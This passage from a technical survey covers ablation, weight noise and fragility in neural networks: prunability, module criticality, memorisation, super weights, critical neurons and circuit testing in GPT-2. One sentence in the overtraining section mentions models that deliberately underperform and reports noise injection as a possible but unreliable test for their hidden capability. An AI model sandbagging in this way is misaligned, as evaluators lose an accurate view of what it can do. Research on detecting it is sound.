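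The claim about description length is sound for shuffled labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a list of random labels takes about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂10) to describe, and no rule can shorten it. The claim is less certain for networks trained on correct labels, because the network that generalises better may have learned a more complicated rule.

A network with a short description also doesn't necessarily use few units. Training may not find the most compact solution, and a network can spread a simple rule over all its units. The paper's results on batch normalisation show that a network can use many units without depending on each one. This technique rescales each unit's activations during training, using their mean and variance over a small batch of examples. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently much more robust to ablation than networks trained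 without it. Yet their feature maps carried more information about the class and were less selective for any single class.

The last part of the argument assumes that a memorising network doesn't store spare copies of information. Training with dropout favours spare copies because random units are often missing. Suppose that recalling a label takes ten pieces of information and the network stores each in three units. If a share p of the units is missing, the chance that all ten pieces survive is about (1 − p³)¹⁰, which is 92% when a fifth of the units are missing but only 26% when half are. Training with 20% dropout would therefore favour storing three copies, but would only weakly favour storing more.

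Morcos and colleagues trained networks to classify digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Higher rates made random labels harder to memorise, so training took longer and ended with a worse fit. Networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random labels both lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels became much more fragile, while those trained on correct labels stayed robust at all three rates. A test for overfitting in a network trained with dropout should therefore remove a considerably larger share of units than dropout did.

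### A test on 324 networks

In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a closely related test on a larger and more varied set of networks. They removed weights instead of units from 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured each network's prunability, the smallest share of its weights that it can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%, and compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

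They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.65 when they removed the smallest weights first and 0.58 when they removed weights at random, so prunability correctly predicted which of two networks generalised better about 80% of the time.

The prediction was much weaker when the networks differed in only one setting. Tau then averaged about 0.22 for removing the smallest weights:

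| Setting that varied | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 |
| Depth | 0.23 |
| Width | 0.16 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 |

The high value for dropout is hard to interpret. Dropout improves generalisation and also trains a network to withstand ablation, so generalisation and prunability could be correlated even if prunability did not detect memorisation. For data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), prunability was no better than guessing.

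Two measures that involve no ablation did better over the whole set. The sum of training losses over the course of training gave a tau of 0.71. A measure based on margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary at which the network's answer would change, gave 0.81. Small margins could also explain why memorising networks are fragile. If their training examples lie close to the boundary, a small disturbance will change many answers, however many units the network uses. This would explain the results with noise equally well.

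Kuhn and colleagues also tested networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Tau was 0.36 for test loss but only 0.13 for test error. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the original ablation curves on a large language model, so it is unknown whether the area under the curve would predict how well such a model generalises.

### Resetting one layer at a time

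Unlike validation loss, ablation can show where a network depends on what it learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this by resetting one layer's weights to their initial values and keeping the other layers as trained. They call a layer critical if the reset greatly increases test error, and ambient if it makes almost no difference.

Unlike zeroing a layer, resetting it removes only what training changed, so the layer still passes on a signal. Zhang and colleagues reset layers to their original random weights in a fully connected digit-classification network with three hidden layers of 256 units, and only the first layer was critical. When they instead gave any layer fresh random weights, accuracy fell to chance. The later layers therefore needed hardly any training, but the trained first layer worked only with those layers' original random weights.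 This means a network may still need its ambient layers.

The number of critical layers depended on the network and the task. Wider networks had more robust later layers, and networks of the same kind were less robust on CIFAR-10 than on the easier digit task. In VGG image classifiers, the early layers were critical and the late ones ambient. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network, often at the start of one of the stages into which it is divided. Most other ResNet blocks even tolerated fresh random weights, probably because each block's input also bypasses it unchanged.

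In the 152-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one of these other blocks raised the test error from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. But resetting all the ambient layers together severely hurt performance, as happens with backup components. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the layers differently, they could reset about half of them at once and the network still performed well.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with many ambient layers is simpler than its size implies. If training changed a layer in ways that don't matter, its weights add little capacity for memorising. Such a network might be expected to generalise better, but counting critical layers doesn't measure generalisation.

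### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned layer resetting into a measure of the whole network. Instead of resetting a module (roughly, one layer) completely, they move its weights part of the way back and add random noise. Its criticality is the smallest value of

α²‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²

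that keeps the average training error below a chosen limit. Here θ₀ and θ_F are the module's weights before and after training, α is the share of the change that remains, and σ is the size of the noise. Both α and σ must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose that training moved the weights of two modules by a distance of 10 each. The first tolerates noise of 0.1 with only a fifth of its change left, so its criticality is 0.2² × 10² / 0.1² = 400. The second needs 90% of its change and tolerates noise of only 0.05, so its criticality is 0.9² × 10² / 0.05² = 32,400. A module is therefore highly critical if the network needs most of what training changed in it and tolerates little noise in its weights. The network's criticality is the sum over its modules. Chatterji and colleagues derive a bound on the test error that rises with a closely related sum, assuming that moving the weights back and adding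 noise doesn't improve the test error.

They compared a ResNet18 trained on correct labels with one trained with a random 20% of the labels corrupted. The second network had higher criticality and a generalisation error of 35%, compared with 4.62% for the first. They then ranked nine architectures, seven convolutional and two fully connected. Kendall's tau between criticality and generalisation error was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, higher than for any of the six other measures they tried.

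A tau of 0.55 means that criticality ranked 28 of the 36 pairs correctly. But 14 of the 36 compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one, and these pairs are easy to rank because the fully connected networks generalise so much worse. Among the 21 pairs of convolutional networks, criticality ranked 14 correctly on each dataset. On CIFAR-100, criticality was lowest for VGG11, which had the largest generalisation error of the seven convolutional networks. The measure is better than chance, but a developer choosing between two good image classifiers shouldn't rely on it alone.

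Criticality can also show which parts of a network become specialised. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) applied an extended measure of criticality to networks trained on ImageNet and then on chest X-rays. Modules nearer the output were more critical, which fits the common view that early layers detect general visual features and later ones adapt to the task.

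### Memorised text in language models

A language model can memorise particular passages while still improving on new text, so its validation loss may not reveal the memorisation. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on about 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. The loss on the repeated stories and the validation loss fell together. Detecting this kind of memorisation requires testing the model on the passages themselves, and ablation can then help to find the parts of the model involved.

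In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights responsible for 64 memorised passages in the Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each weight, they estimated how much the change to that weight from training on a passage would lower the loss on that passage. They summed these estimates over successive stages of training and zeroed the weights with the largest totals.

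In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing 0.002% of the internal weights stopped exact recitation and changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1. Scores from 2,000 steps into training, less than 2% of the way through, also worked but required zeroing about ten times as many weights. Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left the model able to recite only six of the 64 passages, but it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

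These results don't show that the head or the weights store the passages. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the head may carry out a step that all recitation needs. Exact recitation is also very easy to disrupt, because errors accumulate. At 90% accuracy per token, a model would get 32 tokens in a row right only about 3% of the time. About 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed the test even before ablation, apparently because of tiny numerical differences between computers. Eichin and colleagues also used the same passages to choose the weights and to test the ablation, so it is unclear whether removing these weights would stop the model from reciting other passages.

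Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did test other passages. Their method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and removes those along which the loss curves little, on average, over ordinary text. They reason that a memorised passage makes the loss sensitive to a direction that hardly matters for anything else. Averaged over many texts, this sensitivity almost disappears, while the loss remains sensitive to mechanisms that many texts share. The method can therefore find the pieces to remove without a list of memorised passages, although Merullo and colleagues used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

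In OLMo-2 7B, editing three layers reduced exact recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. It reduced recitation of a separate set of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learned which weights to remove from known passages did almost as well on the first set, at 6.0%, but left recitation of the quotations at 60.0%. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so it had a cost, and the cost varied greatly between tasks:

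| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may rely on memorised sums or on precise calculations that few other tasks use, and the ablation doesn't distinguish the two.

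Merullo and colleagues found clearer evidence of overfitting in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Removing the low-curvature pieces from two layers reduced the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. An ablation that improves performance on new data is strong evidence that the removed part was fitting peculiarities of the training set, but detecting the improvement requires held-out data.

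### When memorisation and general ability overlap

Memorised information is often hard to remove without damaging the rest of the model. Ghosal and colleagues compared their repeated stories with passages containing random strings of tokens. They used two methods to locate the neurons involved in memorisation, then removed those neurons. With both methods, validation loss rose more when the memorised text was an ordinary story. A story shares vocabulary and grammar with the other text the model has learned from, so the model can store it partly by adjusting mechanisms it also uses for other text.

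Even memorised wrong labels can depend on general mechanisms. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models that had memorised some wrong answers to two-step questions, such as finding a person's spouse and then the spouse's employer. Removing the signal for the intermediate answer, here the spouse, from the residual stream disrupted the memorised answers, which should have survived if the models had simply looked them up. The paper concludes that the memorised answers rely on the same intermediate results the models use to answer correctly.

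Memorisation is not always harmful, and a unit that responds to particular training examples may still be useful for new ones. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that, in image networks trained without labels, removing the units that memorised most harmed performance on later classification tasks more than removing random units did. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation without ablation, by testing how well an added output can learn random labels from a layer's activations. In its experiments, discouraging memorisation sometimes improved generalisation and sometimes worsened it.

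Ghosal and colleagues tried to keep memorization separate from general language ability during training. They first let repeated passages change only a designated set of neurons. The model learned less well, and removing those neurons still harmed it because other neurons had come to depend on them. Their second method trains the shared neurons on every passage, but also switches on a few extra neurons specific to each passage whenever it appears. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages, and the validation loss matched that of ordinary training.

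## Detecting fragility with ablation and noise

A network is fragile if a small change to it greatly harms its performance. The change might be a slight random shift in every weight, or setting one weight among billions to zero. Networks that memorise their training data are fragile under both noise and ablation, but a network can also become fragile without overfitting.

Fragility is different from importance. Suppose a component outputs 50 on every input and the next layer divides a signal by that output. The component carries no information about the input, so mean and optimal ablation both give a gap of zero. But setting its output to 1 makes the signal 50 times too large, and setting it to 0 leaves the result undefined. An experimenter who only zeroes components cannot tell this component from an important one.

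### Overtraining and weight noise

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, used noise to test whether longer training makes language models more fragile. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on web text, for between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. They then disturbed the weights:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

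Here θ is the trained weights, γ sets the size of the noise, and Σ is the covariance of the weights' random initial values. Because Σ doesn't depend on the amount of training, noise with a given γ has the same absolute size however long the model was trained.

Longer training steadily lowered the perplexity of the undisturbed models, but the same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. The choice of metric doesn't explain this, because a given rise in loss adds less to a low perplexity than to a high one. The damage measured in loss must therefore have grown even faster.

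These opposed trends produce a turning point. The loss of the disturbed model is the loss of the intact model plus the damage from the noise. Early in training, the intact model's loss falls faster than the damage grows, so the disturbed model improves. Later the improvement slows while the damage keeps growing, and the disturbed model gets worse. These invented figures show the effect for noise of two sizes:

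| Training tokens | Intact loss | Loss with noise | Loss with half as much noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.60 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 16 billion | 3.40 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| 32 billion | 3.28 | 3.44 | 3.32 |
| 64 billion | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.29 |
| 128 billion | 3.17 | 3.81 | 3.33 |

The damage in this example doubles with each row. Halving the noise cuts the damage to a quarter and moves the turning point from 32 billion tokens to 64 billion. The factor of four comes from the curvature of the loss, because small random shifts are as likely to go up the slope as down it and the slope's effect averages out. The expected damage is about ½γ² times the sum of hᵢsᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i and sᵢ² is the variance of its starting value. Le Cun and colleagues used the same curvature to estimate the saliency of a weight. Springer and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern in their trained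 models, and larger noise made the turning point come earlier.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, had a similar effect. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate, perplexity on the original web text rose more in models that had trained for longer. They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which learning features one after another must eventually lead to the turning point.

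Springer and colleagues then looked for the effect in OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. Before fine-tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy from 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on human preferences between chatbot answers, the 3-trillion copy scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science exam questions. It was only about as good as a fine-tuned copy from 1.5 trillion tokens. They chose the best learning rate for each copy, so an unsuitable learning rate doesn't explain the result.

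A weakness of the OLMo comparison is that all the copies came from one training run in which the learning rate was still falling. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem with the small models by training each one until its learning rate reached zero. The effect also did not appear in OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,300 for the smaller model, so OLMo-7B may not have trained for long enough. Even so, this is the clearest example of validation loss improving steadily while robustness falls.

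Noise sometimes raises rather than lowers the score of a model that is deliberately underperforming. This makes it a possible test for hidden capability, but a 2025 audit found this signal unreliable.

### Super weights

Adding noise to every weight shows how fragile a network is, but not which weights make it fragile. In some language models, a single weight accounts for much of the fragility. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%, even though some of them were larger than this one. They call such a weight a super weight, and found between one and six in each of the models they list.

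A super weight lies in the last matrix of an MLP block, usually in an early layer. Each coordinate of the block's output is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so if one activation and its weight are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. This produces a huge activation that the residual stream carries through the later layers, at the same position and with the same size whatever the prompt. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrinks this activation by 75%. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a single prompt and looking for matching spikes in the inputs and outputs of these matrices.

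They also removed the super weight and put the huge activation back by hand, and report that this restored about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true share may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the last digit, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721 and may be a copying error. Recovery was about 31% on the other five benchmarks, and only about 10% when measured by loss on Wikipedia text. Most of the super weight's effect must therefore come from something other than the huge activation, perhaps from its smaller effects on all the other tokens.

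Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. In five, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and perplexity became infinite for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal.

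The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because Subramanian and colleagues searched for the weights differently in the second group. They acknowledge that looking for activation spikes might find critical weights that a ranking by size misses. Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor guide, since thousands of weights in Llama-7B are larger than its super weight but hardly matter. The null result therefore shows that removing a model's largest weights can be harmless, but these five models may still have super weights.

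The degree of concentration varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports removing the single coordinate with the largest activations from two models of similar size. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, began repeating the same tokens whatever the prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy on school mathematics.

### Critical neurons

A model can keep working after losing any single part but fail when a few are removed together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such sets in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They first added noise to the vectors that represent a short text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed neurons in that order until perplexity on the text rose at least tenfold.

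The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, most of them outputs of the same MLP matrices that contain super weights. Zeroing seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text to 3.9 million, from 5.4, and reduced its scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. The neurons were the same for every text longer than about ten tokens and across differently fine-tuned versions of a model.

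For Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four neurons they had found:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 0.24–0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.4 |

The four individual effects add up to only 0.09, so nearly all of the damage comes from their interaction. The search method makes the damage look more like a threshold effect than it is, because it stops at the first neuron that brings the total rise in perplexity above tenfold. But that doesn't explain a jump of more than 60,000-fold at the last neuron. Some models degraded much less sharply. Qwen2.5-32B reached a perplexity of 101 only after 45 neurons were zeroed, and zeroing 1,000 did not raise its perplexity a hundredfold.

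A model with no information could give each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability, for a perplexity of about 128,000. The ablated model's perplexity of 1.6 million is more than ten times higher, so lost information alone cannot explain it. The zeros must be making the model confidently wrong, which is an extreme case of spoofing.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a similar collapse in models that describe images. Zeroing four neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised perplexity from 2–3 to more than 10,000. The same four neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, while removing four random neurons had a negligible effect. Removing 17–30% of the neurons in the part that processes images caused a different failure, in which the text no longer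 matched the picture but perplexity stayed low.

A second model, InstructBLIP, seemed much more robust and collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons. However, Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by gradient. Qin and colleagues found that a gradient-based ranking missed the critical neurons in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. InstructBLIP's language part is also a fine-tuned version of Llama, and Yu and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models kept their super weights in the same places. A better search might show that InstructBLIP also depends on only a few neurons.

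### How much of the damage comes from zeroing

All of these experiments set something to zero, which is far from normal for an activation that is usually in the thousands. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared setting such activations to zero with setting them to their means. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four activations in a layer's output are huge. They occur on the first token and the first full stop or line break, and the largest averages about 2,557, while a typical activation is about 0.2. Setting these huge activations to zero in one layer made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

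So the model depends on these activations being large but makes almost no use of how they vary. Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases. In later layers, attention heads attend mostly to the tokens with huge activations and copy nearly constant values from them.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

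| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing values with their mean was harmless in every model shown, while setting them to zero caused damage that ranged from slight to total. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Their results are also relevant to the replication by Subramanian and colleagues, who found no fragile weights in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing that model's two largest weights has no effect, but the model still depends heavily on a few huge activations.

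The critical neurons may well produce these same activations, since most of those neurons lie in the matrices that create them. If so, replacing the neurons' outputs with a carefully chosen mean would do almost no damage. An activation of 2,557 that occurs on one token of a 4,096-token text averages about 0.6 over the whole text, so inserting that average would be nearly as destructive as inserting zero. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing separate means for the first token and for later ones.

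Qin and colleagues provide a partial answer by multiplying the outputs of Llama-3.3-70B's seven critical neurons by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| −5 | 189 |

Halving the neurons' outputs does little harm, and reversing their signs does far less harm than zeroing them. If the neurons mattered because of a signal they carried, reversing it should be worse than removing it. Performance seems to depend mainly on the outputs being large, whatever their sign.

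Normalisation could explain this. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, argues that a few extreme activations serve to rescale all the others. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides every coordinate of the residual stream by their root mean square. Suppose a token has 2,048 coordinates, of which four are 1,000 and the rest about 0.2. The divisor is then about 44. Setting one, two or three of the large values to zero lowers it to 38, 31 or 22, so the ordinary coordinates at most double after normalisation. Setting all four to zero lowers the divisor to 0.2, which makes the ordinary coordinates about 220 times as large as in the intact model. Halving all four large values gives a divisor of 22, and reversing their signs leaves it at 44.

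This toy calculation reproduces the sudden collapse at the last neuron and the mild effects of halving and reversal. With a factor of 0.3, however, the divisor would still be about 13, so the calculation doesn't explain why that factor is already disastrous. Qin and colleagues reject normalisation as the cause, but their evidence is weak. They report that the ablation changed the RMSNorm values by exactly zero on average, which is hard to believe when the outputs changed so much. They also found that removing the normalisation from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse, but every other layer still had it.

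### Retraining after removal

Retraining a damaged network shows whether the damage is repairable. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small was an extreme case of repairable damage.

The damage from removing a super weight also seems repairable. In *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher zeroed one of OLMo-1B's super weights, which raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then trained one row of the affected matrix for 400 steps to imitate the intact model's predictions, keeping everything else fixed. Perplexity fell to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in loss.

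The training spread the repair over many entries of the row rather than just restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model considerably worse. OLMo-1B, at least, broke when this weight was removed but could learn to work without it. By contrast, *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a small, simply structured change to a weight matrix, returned LLaMA 2 7B's super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value.

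Changing only such weights can be as harmful as removing them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on four-option science questions, its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they tried only one random selection.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, looked for damage that retraining cannot repair. They divided the individual weights of three image classifiers into tenths by absolute size. The largest tenth was fragile. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to each of these weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. But at most about a quarter of the largest weights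 were also in the tenth whose individual removal did the most damage, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues then set one tenth of the weights to zero, held those weights there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, which is chance level. (The paper's abstract gives a much smaller lasting loss, of 10–20%.) When Chen and colleagues divided that tenth more finely, only removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage. The networks recovered almost fully from the loss of the other parts.

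Chen and colleagues caution that removing a tenth of the weights also reduces a network's capacity. Lost capacity is unlikely to explain the effect of removing the narrow band, because 0.1% of ResNet-18 is only about 11,000 of its 11 million weights. The location of those weights is a more plausible explanation. Layers in which each unit has few connections usually have larger weights, so the band might include most of a small layer that every signal has to pass through. Retraining could not restore those connections, because the removed weights had to stay at zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers would show whether the damage depends on these particular weights or only on their location.

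## Testing a proposed circuit by ablation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use ablation to test explanations as well as to measure importance. Once they have proposed a circuit for a behaviour, they remove it to test whether it is necessary, and remove everything else to test whether it is sufficient.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Its 26 attention heads fall into seven classes, shown here with their roles in the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

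| Class | Role in this sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same by finding the mark left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
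| Name-movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name-movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-movers | Copy the name when the name-movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. They first replaced what each head sends directly to the logits with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This identified the name-movers and the negative name-movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name-movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

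They also used the model's weights to check some of the proposed roles. For example, they calculated what a name-mover head would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are removed. So the 26 heads are, at most, sufficient in combination with the MLP blocks.

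### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over sentences with three different names. Means over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. They calculated the means separately for each sentence template, which kept the grammatical information. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads had no proposed role.

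Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, and F(M) the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, where C∖K means C without K.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there is a subset K of the other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

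Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the full model's to test whether the circuit is sufficient. Completeness repeats the comparison after the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. When K is the whole circuit, this tests necessity, because the model without the circuit must perform as badly as a model with every head ablated.

Suppose a network contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and scores 1 if either is intact and 0 otherwise. C₁ is faithful because it scores 1 on its own, the same as the whole network. But C₁ is not complete, because removing all of its components reduces its own score to 0, while the whole network still scores 1 with C₂ intact. The two circuits together are complete.

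They are also minimal, even though removing any single part of C₁ does not harm the network. When K = C₂, the backup is already missing, so removing a necessary part of C₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0. Without the subset K in the definition, every component with a backup would count as unnecessary.

The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the whole model's 3.56. The incompleteness scores were small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they built the set of heads to remove one head at a time, making the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09. Completeness has to hold for every subset, so the circuit fails this criterion. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low, since some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

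Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backups, the negative name-movers and some of the other heads. It was even more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, perhaps because leaving out the negative name-movers raised the logit difference and offset other losses. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore prefer a circuit that omits heads the model clearly uses. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, although the more aggressive search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

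Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly changed how well they approximated the model.

Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict the model's mistakes on new inputs. The IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the correct name as well should confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. However, the result doesn't depend on a choice of replacement value, because no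 component was ablated.

### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time. ACDC, short for automated circuit discovery, searches by ablating one connection after another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output.
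2. Start at the output and work backwards.
3. At each edge, replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted input, such as an IOI sentence with three different names. Only the component at the receiving end gets the replacement.
4. Measure how much this increases the divergence from the intact model's predictions. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

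The rule is therefore to remove edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(M ‖ C∖e) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ.

A high threshold gives a small circuit that imitates the model less well. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but not the total. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied ACDC to Pythia-410M, whose graph has 80,581 edges, with a threshold of about 0.00025. They removed about 96% of the edges, so the rule would have allowed a total divergence of up to 19. The actual figure was 0.29. (Their printed formula leaves out the subtraction, but a limit of 0.00025 on the total would be inconsistent with this result.)

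ACDC handles backups badly because it tests each edge only once. If either of two edges is enough for the task, removing the first one tested does no damage, and the second then becomes necessary. The final circuit contains only one of them (which one depends on the search order), so it may be faithful but incomplete.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC recovers most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand, and finds a rough outline of a new one for predicting gendered pronouns. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes. Matching a circuit found by hand is also a limited test, because such circuits can be incomplete, as the IOI circuit is.

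### Causal scrubbing

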